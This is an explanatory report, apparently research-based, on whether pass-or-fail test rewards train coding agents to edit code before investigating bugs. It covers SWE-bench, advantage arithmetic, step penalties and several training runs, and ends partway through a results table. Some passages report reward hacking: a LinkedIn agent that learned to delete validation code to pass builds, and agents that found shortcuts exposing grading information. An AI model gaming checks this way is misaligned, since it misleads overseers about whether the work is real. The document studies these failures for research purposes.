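# Do test-based rewards train coding agents to edit before they investigate?

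## Coding agents, test-based rewards and what counts as investigation

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to search a software project's files, change them and run commands. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. For coding agents, the score usually comes from automated tests. An attempt scores 1 if the final code passes and 0 if it fails, regardless of the steps the agent took.

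A careful programmer who receives a bug report reproduces the fault and looks for its cause before changing any code. If a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful diagnosis, training on test results might teach agents to guess. The evidence on whether this happens in practice is hard to understand without some vocabulary.

### What an agent does during an attempt

A software project's files and their history make up its repository. The model can access the repository only through a surrounding program, the scaffold, which passes along the model's commands and returns the results. The scaffold also supplies the instructions and limits the number of turns. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) uses a scaffold in which the agent can run shell commands, search and open files, replace a range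 of lines, and submit, which ends the attempt. The agent starts with the text of the bug report, then alternates between writing a command, often with some reasoning, and reading the output. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, the actions and their results.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates commands that list, read or edit files, which work on any repository, from commands that run the project's own code, which need all the project's software dependencies. An agent can read extensively and look for a suspicious line using only the first kind, but it has to run code to see the bug happen.

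A model can decide when to edit only to the extent that its scaffold lets it choose the order of work. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey of 133 studies, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrast fixed workflows, where a designer prescribes localization, repair and validation in turn, with agents that choose each step themselves. Many systems mix the two designs.

### How a bug report becomes a graded task

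Most tasks of this kind are built the way Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built those in *SWE-bench*. They used GitHub, a website where programmers keep repositories, report problems as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests". They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

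Each remaining pull request contains a fix and the tests contributed with it. Jimenez and colleagues restored the repository to its state before the pull request, added only the new tests and ran them. Then they added the fix and ran the tests again. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, which a correct fix must make pass. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. They excluded pull requests with no fail-to-pass test and those whose tests call functions that only the fix introduced, since nobody could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

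The agent gets the issue text and the old repository, but not the human fix or the new tests. When it submits, the grader applies its patch (the list of lines it changed), adds the tests and runs them. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. When investigating, the agent must usually write something to trigger the fault before it can see it, because the repository lacks the test that exposes it. The agent also has a lot of code to search, since an average SWE-bench repository has about 438,000 lines outside its tests, of which the human fix changed about 33.

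SWE-bench Verified, on which many training studies score their agents, is a subset of 500 of these tasks. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), professional developers vetted the tasks, with three annotators for each, to remove vague issues and misleading tests. Training needs more than 500 tasks. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks from a similar collection and kept 7,249. The tasks they discarded included those whose tests gave different results across 50 runs. Other groups have models write the tests, and *SWE-RM* (2025) warns that such tests are an unreliable measure of correctness.

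### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

In outline, a round of reinforcement learning begins with the current model attempting the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model's choices vary a little at random. The grader scores each attempt, and an update then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. Golubev and colleagues use ten attempts per task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes larger batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts each.

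Each update depends on the advantage, which is how far an attempt's score is above or below the average for attempts at the same task. If four attempts in ten pass, the average score is 0.4, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.6 and each failing attempt has an advantage of -0.4 (the usual methods then rescale these numbers). If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so *CodeMidas* (2026) keeps only tasks that produce both successes and failures.

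Golubev and colleagues' method applies a single advantage to every token the model wrote during an attempt, so the command that found the faulty line gets the same training signal as an earlier, pointless detour. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) argues more generally that pass-or-fail feedback across tens or hundreds of steps often doesn't show which decisions contributed to success.

An outcome reward is given once, at the end of an attempt, for the result alone. It is practical because it is easy to check whether a test suite passes. Rewarding the trajectory is harder because nobody has a good definition of a correct one, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) points out.

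A process reward depends on the steps an agent takes during an attempt. In *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for example, a second language model reads the whole trajectory and scores it on seven points. Six of them, which carry 85% of the weight, concern the agent's own checks, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduces the issue and whether it respected a failing result. The score is given only once, but it is a process reward because it depends on what the agent did along the way. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes models that score intermediate behavior as a supplement to tests, so a training run may well use both kinds of reward.

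Reward labels in the literature are not always reliable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists the work of Golubev and colleagues under process reward, although that work gives a test score only at the end and zero for every earlier step. Golubev and colleagues also penalize long attempts. The penalty starts at a set number of steps and grows until, at the turn limit, it cancels the whole reward for passing. Investigation takes steps, so this kind of reward can discourage it somewhat, even though the penalty applies to steps of any kind.

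### The parts of an investigation

Investigation is everything an agent does to learn what is wrong before it changes the code. It has four parts. An agent can do them in almost any order and can skip any one without skipping the others.

Reading means opening the issue, the code and the documentation. Reproduction means running something that makes the reported fault appear. Fault localization narrows the search to the files and lines that cause it. Diagnosis explains why those lines produce the fault. *Avoiding the Swamp*, a set of East Carolina University lecture notes for programming students, also separates localization from diagnosis, with the programmer first finding roughly where the mistake is and then what it is.

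*Scientific Debugging*, by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, gives the fullest account of diagnosis. The programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause, derives a prediction from it, runs an experiment and compares the result with the prediction. Zeller's example is a small program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. One hypothesis is that the sorting routine is faulty, which predicts that the routine receives correct input. Inspecting the running program refutes this, because the routine receives three numbers instead of two. The next hypothesis is that the wrong count causes the failure, and it is supported when setting the count to 2 by hand makes the output correct. In the last round, the programmer traces the count to the line that supplies it, and changing that line makes the failure go away. By then the programmer has an explanation that fits everything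 seen so far and predicts what the repair will do.

Zeller suggests ten minutes of quick-and-dirty debugging before turning to this full procedure, because simple problems deserve simple treatment and one cannot always tell in advance which problems are simple. A course reading from MIT gives the same ten-minute rule. So an attempt that changes the main code before gathering evidence about the fault (an edit-first attempt) is not automatically a bad one. When an error message points directly to an obvious mistake, an attempt that gathers evidence before any such change (an investigate-first attempt) may take longer with no benefit.

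Editing and investigating also overlap, because an edit can be an experiment. Zeller's last test was to change a line and run the program again. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) prompts a language model to follow Zeller's cycle and offers it small edits as one way to test a prediction. An early edit in a trajectory is therefore ambiguous until one looks at what the agent did next.

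### One bug, two trajectories

Consider an invented bug. A small program for shopkeepers loads orders from a text file and shows them in pages. A user reports: "My file has ten orders. With five per page, page 2 shows only four. The last order is missing." The user attaches the file. The paging function looks like this:

```python
def page(items, number, size):
    start = (number - 1) * size
    last = len(items) - 1
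    return items[start:min(start + size, last)]
```

Python counts positions from 0, and a slice stops just before its end position. With ten orders, `last` is 9, so page 2 holds positions 5 to 8, which is four orders. Deleting the `- 1` in the third line fixes the bug. The hidden fail-to-pass test fetches page 2 of ten orders and passes only if it contains five. The project's existing tests check only first pages and have always passed.

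The edit-first agent searches for "page", opens the file, notices `len(items) - 1`, deletes the `- 1` and submits. That takes four commands.

The investigate-first agent reads the same function but then writes a short script that loads the user's file and prints page 2. Four orders appear, so it has reproduced the fault. It prints how many orders reach `page` and gets ten, so the missing order is lost inside the function. It suspects that the slice ends one position early and predicts that the end value is 9 when it should be 10. It prints the value and gets 9. It deletes the `- 1` only after this check. It runs the script again, sees five orders, runs the existing tests and submits.

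The two patches are identical, and each receives a reward of 1. If some other attempts at the task failed, both trajectories get the same positive advantage, and the update makes both the guess and the diagnosis more likely. Peng and colleagues call the outcome reward "indifferent" to how a patch passed.

Now move the fault. The report and the attached file stay the same, but the paging function is correct, because its last line reads `min(start + size, last + 1)`. The trouble is in the code that loads the file:

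```python
rows = text.split("\n")[:-1]
```

This line splits the text at each line break and discards the last piece. That piece is empty if the file ends with a line break, but the user's file does not, so the code discards the tenth order.

The edit-first agent opens the paging function, sees the same `len(items) - 1`, deletes the `- 1` and submits. The edit is harmless because Python ignores a slice end beyond the end of a list, but page 2 still shows four orders because only nine reach the function. The fail-to-pass test, which loads a file without a final line break, fails. Running the project's existing tests would not have exposed the bug, because all of their files end with a line break.

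The investigate-first agent repeats the same steps, but this time it finds at the second step that only nine orders reach `page`, so the loss happens earlier. It suspects the `[:-1]` in the loading code, predicts that adding a line break at the end of the file will restore the tenth order, and confirms this. It replaces the line with `rows = text.splitlines()`, which handles files with or without a final line break, and passes.

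This time only the investigation earns the reward. Its advantage is positive and the guess's is negative, so the update makes the model more likely to investigate, even though the reward doesn't measure investigation. The net effect over a whole training set depends on how often guesses succeed and how much the extra steps count against investigating. It also matters what the edit-first agent does after its edit. If it had run the user's example, it would have seen four orders again and could have started over, with the failed edit as its first evidence.

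A worse way to pass the tests is special-casing, which means writing code that satisfies those particular tests without solving the general problem. Zeller's slides, *Fixing the Defect*, parody this with a programmer who finds that a function gives a wrong result for the input 17 and adds a line that sets the right result for that input. Neither agent in the example does this. The edit-first agent found a genuine fix the first time and made an honest but wrong guess the second time.

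### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that test-based rewards make agents edit too soon can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that test-based rewards do not directly reward investigation. This is true by definition when the reward depends only on the outcome. *SWE-RM* describes it as a limit of test feedback, which cannot distinguish between two trajectories with the same outcome.

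The further claim that training on such a reward reduces investigation does not follow from the first. Training can increase investigation even if the reward does not measure it, as happens with the loading bug, where investigating leads to a pass. Testing the claim requires comparing the same model before and after training, in the same scaffold. Early edits by a finished agent are weak evidence, because they could have other causes. Peng and colleagues, for instance, first train their model on about 107,000 trajectories produced by other models, and it may learn its habits from those. Instructions may matter too. The Chromium browser project instructs coding agents not to make speculative fixes and to read more files when they are not confident.

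The remaining claim is that the habit of editing before investigating carries over to other work. A model that has learned to patch Python projects immediately might also change a server's settings before reading its logs, or answer a research question before looking anything up. It might just as easily limit the habit to situations that resemble its training tasks, which start with a GitHub issue and end with a submit command. Even if investigation clearly dropped on coding tasks, only tests on other kinds of work could show whether the habit carries over.

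## Theory: when a pass-or-fail reward favors editing first

Whether training on test results makes an agent investigate more or less depends on how much investigation raises the chance of passing and on the drawbacks of taking extra steps. An algebraic model with two strategies shows when to expect each outcome.

### One score for every step

The leave-one-out rule, which *Back to Basics* (2024) took up for language models, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

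A_k = R_k − (mean reward of the other K − 1 attempts)

Here K is the number of attempts, R_k is the reward of attempt k (1 or 0), and A_k is its advantage. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) and *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both use this rule to train coding agents.

In the earlier example of four passes in ten attempts, leaving each attempt's own reward out of the average gives each passing attempt 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 and each failing attempt −4/9 = −0.44, compared with 0.6 and −0.4 when the average includes all ten. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the two rules always differ by a constant factor (10/9 in this example), so the choice between them hardly matters here. Leaving out an attempt's own reward makes the comparison independent of what that attempt did, and the estimated update is then correct on average, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning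 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Every step of an attempt still gets the same advantage, so a lucky edit that passes gets 0.67, and so does each command in a careful diagnosis that leads to a pass. When an attempt fails, its useful steps are penalized too. Cui and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may have found the right file. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that answer questions by searching.

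Shared credit doesn't favor guessing on average. If reading the changelog makes no difference to the result, attempts that include it pass as often as attempts that don't, and over many attempts the upward and downward updates cancel. When a step helps, the upward updates outweigh the downward ones. But sharing credit makes the updates noisy, so training needs many attempts to separate a useful step from steps that happened to accompany it.

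A step's contribution to the final reward can be measured directly, but doing so takes a lot of compute. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore the repository to its state just before a chosen step, have the agent take a different action, and let it continue to the end. The difference between the two final rewards estimates what the original step contributed.

### Two strategies compared

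Suppose an agent attempts one task many times. In a share x of the attempts it investigates first, and these pass with probability p_I. In the rest it edits first, and these pass with probability p_E. An investigating attempt earns p_I on average, while the attempts it is compared with are a mixture that earns x·p_I + (1 − x)·p_E. The expected advantage of investigating is the difference:

p_I − [x·p_I + (1 − x)·p_E] = (1 − x)(p_I − p_E)

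The same subtraction for editing first gives −x(p_I − p_E). So if taking more steps doesn't lower the reward, training favors whichever strategy passes more often, however small the difference.

Let x be 0.5. If a bug is well hidden, an agent might pass 70% of the time when it investigates first and 30% when it edits first. The expected advantage of investigating is then 0.5 × 0.40 = +0.20. If the bug is easy to find, the pass rates might be 62% and 60%, and the advantage is only 0.5 × 0.02 = +0.01.

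An advantage of +0.01 is hard to distinguish from random variation. Because each attempt only passes or fails, it takes about 4,800 attempts that edit first and 4,800 that investigate first before a gap of 0.02 is twice its standard error. For a gap of 0.40, about 11 of each are enough. Golubev and colleagues collected about 3,000 attempts per round in the first stage of their training (300 tasks, ten attempts each). If half of those investigated first, the plain-sight gap of 0.02 would be about as large as its standard error in a single round.

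### What the extra steps cost

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.003 and investigating takes ten extra steps. The extra penalty of 0.03 exceeds the plain-sight gap of 0.02, so the expected advantage of investigating becomes 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.03) = −0.005. Training now favors editing first, although investigating still fixes more bugs. For the hidden bug, the advantage falls only from 0.20 to 0.185. In general, training favors investigating only if p_I − p_E is larger than the number of extra steps times the penalty per step.

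Actual penalties per turn can be much higher than 0.003. Golubev and colleagues use a length penalty that starts after ten turns and cancels the whole reward at the turn limit. The limit was 40 turns in the first stage and 80 in the second, so each turn beyond the tenth lowers the reward by about 0.033 in the first stage and 0.014 in the second. Ten such turns of investigation would have to raise the pass rate by 33 percentage points to offset the penalty in the first stage, and by 14 in the second. In theory, this is a strong incentive to keep attempts short, though the average attempt grew longer in the second stage.

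A reward can also penalize particular kinds of steps. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) adds penalties for long responses and tool errors to a pass-or-fail reward, and limits the combined penalty to 0.25 per turn. Reproducing a bug often means running code that crashes. If the scaffold counts that crash as a tool error, the agent is penalized for successfully reproducing the bug.

Discounting also penalizes extra steps, though less visibly, by multiplying the final reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step taken. At 0.99 per step, ten extra steps multiply the reward by 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so p_I must exceed p_E by about 10.6% in relative terms. If editing first passes 60% of the time, investigating has to pass more than 66.3% of the time, which it again fails to do in the plain-sight case. At 0.95 per step, the required margin is 67%, so investigating for ten extra steps could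 never beat an edit-first rate of 60%, because it would have to pass more than 100% of the time.

A fixed penalty also lowers the reward for failed attempts, whereas discounting leaves a reward of zero unchanged. On a hard task where editing first passes 5% of the time, investigating first must pass more than 8% of the time to earn a higher average reward under the fixed penalty of 0.03, but only a little over 5.5% under discounting at 0.99.

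*ProCredit* (2026) calls this effect a "length tax". With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, agents' attempts were 9% shorter than under standard training for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 20% shorter for one with 9 billion. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard tasks. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), agents also took more steps on average as the discount factor rose, and they gathered too much information as it approached 1.

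However, an agent can take fewer steps and still gather as much information. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the hidden number was larger or smaller. Stronger discounting moved the model toward binary search, which gains the most information from each guess. Discounting might similarly lead a coding agent to replace five vague searches with one good experiment. And most coding agents are probably trained without discounting, because a discount factor of 1 is standard for language models, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

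Length can affect training even when the reward doesn't explicitly penalize it. The original version of GRPO, a common method that compares attempts in groups, averages the update over the length of each attempt. It therefore reinforces each word of a long success less than each word of a short one, and penalizes each word of a long failure less than each word of a short one. Together AI removed this averaging because it lengthens incorrect responses.

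### Turn limits

Every scaffold limits how long an agent can run, so whether a pass-or-fail reward favors investigating first depends on how training treats attempts that run out of turns. Suppose agents that investigate first run out of turns in 15% of attempts and pass 70% of the rest, while agents that edit first always finish and pass 60% of the time. If training counts unfinished attempts as failures, investigating first passes 0.85 × 0.70 = 59.5% of the time, so the reward slightly favors editing first. If training ignores unfinished attempts, the reward favors investigating first, 70% to 60%.

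Together AI ignores overlong attempts. It says an agent may "stumble upon correct patches" without knowing it and then change random files, so rewarding the attempt would reinforce the aimless changes too. Rewarding only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work first. Golubev and colleagues see a danger in discarding overlong attempts, because in many of them the agent is repeating itself in a loop, and without a penalty it has no reason to stop.

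*SWE-Master* (2026) takes a middle course. When an attempt runs out of turns, text or time, the scaffold now submits whatever is in the repository and grades it, with a penalty coefficient of 0.5 for not submitting voluntarily. About 20% of attempts had run out this way, mostly because the agent kept repeating checks or wrote tests so strict that its own patch could not pass them. The penalty mainly discourages excessive checking after an edit. It would discourage investigation before the edit only if that investigation used up turns needed later.

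### Tasks that teach nothing

A task whose attempts all pass or all fail gives no training signal, and the pass rate determines how often that happens. At a pass rate of 50%, nearly all groups of ten attempts contain both a pass and a failure, but only about 18% do at a pass rate of 2% or 98%.

The bugs that most need investigation may be the ones that every attempt fails. An agent that finds the faulty file but writes a bad patch gets the same zero reward as one that edits at random, and if all ten attempts fail, training doesn't reinforce the good localization. Very easy bugs don't teach investigation either, because every strategy passes. The agent learns about investigation from tasks in between, where some attempts pass and others fail for reasons connected to how it worked.

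A step penalty changes this, but in a way that works against investigation. Li and Shi (2026) show in *RLVP* that when all results are equal, any remaining difference in reward supplies the whole training signal. If ten attempts all pass, five in 12 turns and five in 22, the first-stage penalty of Golubev and colleagues gives them rewards of 0.93 and 0.60. Their method divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group, so the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. In a group with five quick passes and five quick failures, the passes would also get +1 and the failures −1. So on tasks that the agent always solves, the update favors short attempts as strongly as it favors passing on other tasks. Golubev and colleagues later removed tasks with high success rates, which should limit the effect.

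When every attempt fails, training favors the attempt with the smallest penalty. Li and Shi found that penalties without any reward for success reduced task success to zero in every run, because the agent could avoid all penalties by doing nothing.

### What the two-strategy model leaves out

The model assumes that training changes how often the agent uses each strategy but not the strategy's pass rate. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) make the same assumption in a more general analysis, *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, and report some evidence for it. On arithmetic and mathematics problems, training shifted models toward the reasoning patterns that succeeded most often, while each pattern's success rate sometimes stayed nearly constant. This may not hold for coding agents, because training may also make them better at investigating or guessing.

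In their analysis, a small difference in success rate can greatly change how often the model uses each pattern. Many training methods include a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, each pattern's share is proportional to its starting share times exp(p/β), where p is its success rate. A typical β is 0.001, so a 0.02 advantage for investigating first multiplies its odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million. If per-step penalties turn that advantage into a disadvantage of 0.01, the odds fall by a factor of about 22,000. Real training stops long before this optimum, so the formula indicates which pattern training favors but is a poor guide to the size of the change.

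With more than two strategies, the best one can become less common before it dominates. Suppose an agent investigates in 5% of attempts and passes 70% of those, edits first in 70% and passes half, and acts aimlessly in the remaining 25% and passes 10%. The average pass rate is 41%. In the simplified model of Chen, Li and Zou, the push on a strategy is its share of attempts times its pass rate minus the average. Editing first gets 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.063, and investigating gets 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.0145. Editing first gains share, while aimless attempts lose it and investigation also shrinks for a while. Chen, Li and Zou prove that the best strategy eventually wins, but this can take extremely long if it starts out rare. A short training run could therefore reduce investigation even when investigating is the best strategy and carries no penalty.

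Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for GRPO and two similar methods. Under conditions typical of current training, the model ends up using a single strategy almost every time it attempts a given question, while its accuracy holds up. The theorem does not guarantee that this strategy is the best one. They define a strategy as a group of attempts whose probabilities training updates raise or lower together, and on mathematics problems these groups matched recognizable solution methods. It is an open question whether "investigate first" is one such group for a coding agent, since real attempts mix reading, small edits and experiments in many orders.

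An experiment that reveals the cause of a bug raises the pass rate only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. An agent that uses evidence poorly therefore gets little reward for collecting it, and an agent that collects little evidence gets little practice in using it. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this trap self-locking and proves, under technical assumptions, that an agent weak at both collecting and using evidence can improve only slowly.

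Their experiments used other kinds of task, including one in which a model diagnoses a patient by asking questions. Rewards rose during training, but the amount of new information per question did not. Replacing every answer from the patient with "Unknown" reduced the score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training, but only from 61 to 55.5 after training. The trained model had come to rely more on the opening description. The coding equivalent would be an agent that gets better at guessing from the issue text, which raises p_E and narrows the gap further.

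### When to expect less investigation, and when more

Training should reduce investigation when the extra steps cost more than they add to the pass rate. Five conditions make this more likely:

- Investigation barely changes the test result, as with a bug in plain sight.
- Steps cost something, through a penalty, discounting or a turn limit that counts unfinished attempts as failures.
- The tests are weak. If they accept half of all wrong patches, pass rates of 70% and 30% become 85% and 65%, and the gap is cut in half.
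- The agent can guess the answer, because the issue text names the faulty line or because the model remembers the project's actual fix from its earlier training.
- Every training task needs an edit, so the agent never gains anything by finding out whether there is a bug at all.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Golubev and colleagues observe that a reward for success alone encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost". In the plain-sight example, the pass rates were 62% for investigating first and 60% for editing first. If one task in ten requires no change, and investigating first gets half of those tasks right while editing first always fails them, the rates become 60.8% and 54%. The gap grows from 2 points to 6.8.

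If investigating doesn't affect the result and extra steps aren't penalized, the theory predicts no systematic change in how much the agent investigates. Li and Shi tested something close to this with system-administration and customer-service tasks whose rules, such as reading before changing anything, did not affect whether the agent succeeded. Agents rewarded only for success learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. This shows that outcome rewards don't teach such rules, which is a weaker finding than showing that they remove an existing habit.

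Training should increase investigation under the opposite conditions, when causes are hidden, tests are strict, extra steps carry little penalty, and the agent already investigates sometimes and can use what it finds. If an agent can tell from the issue whether a bug's cause is obvious, the same training run should teach it to edit at once when the cause is obvious and to investigate when it isn't. On a benchmark full of obvious bugs, that agent would appear to have learned not to investigate.

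## Training runs: how agents' behavior changed under test-based rewards

In theory, training on test results can make an agent investigate more or less. Most reports on training runs give only scores, but a few also describe the agent's behavior before and after training. In the two runs with the most direct counts of that behavior, agents investigated more by the end. An agent that LinkedIn trained to repair failed builds investigated less, and came to rely on two tools that don't read files.

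### Counts of what agents do before the first edit

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters in three existing scaffolds (OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode). They rewarded only the final test result, with no penalty for extra steps. They restricted network access and hid the repository's history because agents had found shortcuts that exposed grading information. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose by 5.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the scaffold.

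In 420 attempts from the start of training, the agent explored an average of 3.45 files before its first edit. In 420 attempts from the end, it explored an average of 6.92. The share of attempts in which it reproduced the failure before editing rose from 6.7% to 11.2%, and the share in which it ran the test suite at any point rose from 85.0% to 93.6%.

The increase in reproduction is real but small, from roughly 28 attempts to 47. That gap is about 2.3 standard errors if the attempts are independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker if many of them share a task. The trained agent read much more before editing, but in nearly nine attempts in ten it still changed the code without first reproducing the bug.

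The direction of the change fits the theory, which predicts more investigation when extra steps carry no penalty and the agent already investigates sometimes. However, a before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the whole training run. Attributing the change to the pass-or-fail reward would require a second run that differed only in its reward.

*CodeMidas* similarly measures exploration by counting reading and searching calls before the first edit, and finds that this number grew between early and late training. The average number of different commands the agent used to check its work after the last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. The code in the agent's edits also overlapped more with code it had drafted in its reasoning before editing, including on two benchmarks outside the training set.

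These counts measure only activity, and an agent can open seven irrelevant files. A better measure is whether the agent opened a file relevant to the correct fix before its first edit. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for its behavior did this 74.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% for a baseline.

### An agent that settled on two tools

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn agent that repairs code changes that fail to build. The team started from Qwen3-32B and gave it ten tools, including ones for finding, reading and writing files, upgrading a dependency and running a full build. They first fine-tuned the model on successful attempts, many of them by GPT-4.1, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a successful build. After 1,000 training steps,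 the success rate was 27% on the validation tasks, up from 7% for the original model, and 24% on the test tasks, up from 17%.

The original model typically searched for files, read them, wrote a change, ran a build and queried an internal knowledge base. After training, 71% of the model's tool calls were builds, 14% were dependency upgrades, and the other eight tools made up the remaining 15%. Zhu and colleagues compare the original model to a novice who applies recipes, and the trained one to an experienced engineer who identifies root causes.

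There is a good case for their reading. By their count, 81% of the 2,469 errors in the training set concerned dependencies. Other parts of the system also do much of the diagnosis before the agent starts, by reading the build log, selecting the main error and looking up a likely fix. The agent's prompt contains both the error and the recommended fix. In the sample prompt, the error is an outdated version of the build tool Gradle, and the user's instruction is to run the tool that upgrades it. An agent that began by reading source files would waste steps. Running a build is the quickest way to find out whether the fix worked.

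The same numbers also fit an agent that learned one recipe, such as "upgrade the dependency and rebuild", and applies it without investigating. A tally of tool calls can't show that the agent identified a root cause. The 81% is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a keyword filter whose first rule catches every error containing the word "dependency" or "dependencies". The filter would count the sample Gradle error as a dependency error because the message mentions dependencies in passing, although the build tool is at fault.

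Tools other than the build tool make up 29% of calls, so many builds must have come directly after another build, with no change in between. Zhu and colleagues report that the agent learned to rerun builds because the infrastructure was unstable, and that it was aware of this. But the reward alone could produce the habit, even if the agent understood nothing about the failures, because an attempt ends in success as soon as one build passes. If a correct fix fails to build 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, a second try raises its chance of success from 70% to 91%.

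One way to decide between the readings would be to look at errors unrelated to dependencies, since an expert, unlike an agent with a single recipe, would go back to searching and reading for those. Zhu and colleagues don't report these errors separately. Their comparison also spans both stages of training, so some of the shift may come from imitating GPT-4.1. The run is the clearest published case of an agent giving up search and reading during training, but it is weak evidence that the outcome reward caused the change or that the change did any harm on these tasks.

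The results of longer training are less ambiguous. After 3,000 steps the success rate reached 65%, because the agent had started to remove validation code. LinkedIn's full system includes a second language model that reviews each change for lost test coverage, but Zhu and colleagues had switched it off for reinforcement learning and relied on manual spot checks. When an agent can pass by deleting a check, it has no reward incentive to find out why the check failed.

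The learned behavior also depended heavily on its setting. Reinforcement learning took place in a simplified version of LinkedIn's system, and in the full version the trained model did only marginally better than the original model at the same job.

### Same kind of reward, different bugs

If LinkedIn's agent stopped reading because its tasks seldom required it, then changing the tasks should change what an agent learns under the same reward. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model plays two roles. The injector puts a bug into a working repository and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it, and the solver must repair the bug. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. Compared with rewards of 1 and 0, this doubles every advantage but doesn't change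 which attempts score higher.

Wei and colleagues tried three ways of instructing the injector. When they only asked for bugs, it produced superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned the least from these. When they told the injector to remove substantial pieces of code, the solver had to reconstruct the missing functionality, and its score on real issues improved more. A mixture of removed code and reverted historical changes worked best.

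They say the difference arises because removed code forces the solver to understand the repository. This matches the prediction that solvers learn little about investigation from bugs that are easy to see. But they measured only scores, not how much the solver read before editing, and larger bugs could have made it better at writing code without making it more careful.

The solver also has an easier start than an agent with an ordinary bug report. It receives the change that restores the weakened tests instead of a written description of the problem, so it knows exactly which behavior the tests require. It can then reproduce the fault by doing little more than running a test. The trained model still improved on benchmarks that use issues written by people, gaining 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It also outperformed a model that had trained on human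 issue descriptions in the same repositories.

Training only the injector made the model worse at fixing issues, even though the injector has to explore a repository and work out how to run its tests. Practice exploring doesn't seem to help much unless the agent also practices using what it finds.

### DeepSWE and the checks around an edit

Together AI and its partners trained DeepSWE from Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks, using reinforcement learning alone. Because there was no imitation stage, this run avoids one weakness of the LinkedIn comparison. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the patch passed a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% within 200 training steps.

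Together AI was surprised that the agent learned during training to consider edge cases, such as unusual inputs and data types, and to look for existing tests that its change might break. In the published example, after the agent has passed its own reproduction tests, it reviews how its fix works, considers other inputs, writes a detailed script to try them, and then finds and runs the repository's tests.

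Most of this careful work comes after the edit, so it is evidence more about verification than about investigation. The length of the trained agent's reasoning is more relevant to the question. The agent often wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning in a single step when locating the bug and planning the fix, but only 100 to 200 when scrolling through a file or searching for a term.

Together AI calls these examples anecdotes. It gives no rates for the untrained model, which may already have checked edge cases sometimes. The examples show that an agent can work carefully after training on only a 0/1 reward, but not how often it does or whether it investigates more than before.

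In the same run, Together AI left overlong attempts out of the update to avoid rewarding patches that an agent had stumbled upon. It excluded every attempt that reached the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit. In a test with a smaller model, this masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward that occurred without it.

Masking removes lucky attempts only if they run until they hit a limit. An agent that guesses correctly, edits one line and submits after four commands still gets the full reward, because it submitted deliberately. Masking therefore does little to encourage agents to investigate before they edit.

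### Why turns do not measure investigation

During DeepSWE's training, the average number of steps per attempt rose while the average response became shorter. SWE-MILE reports exact numbers for its outcome-reward baseline, which shows the same pattern. For this baseline, Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO, with a test-based reward and a small penalty for badly formatted tool calls. The last column below is the average number of output tokens divided by the average number of turns.

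| Benchmark | Model | Tasks solved | Turns | Output tokens | Output tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Before training | 53.6% | 79.6 | 47,426 | 596 |
| SWE-bench Verified | After training | 58.2% | 113.5 | 29,447 | 259 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Before training | 30.8% | 85.8 | 32,649 | 381 |
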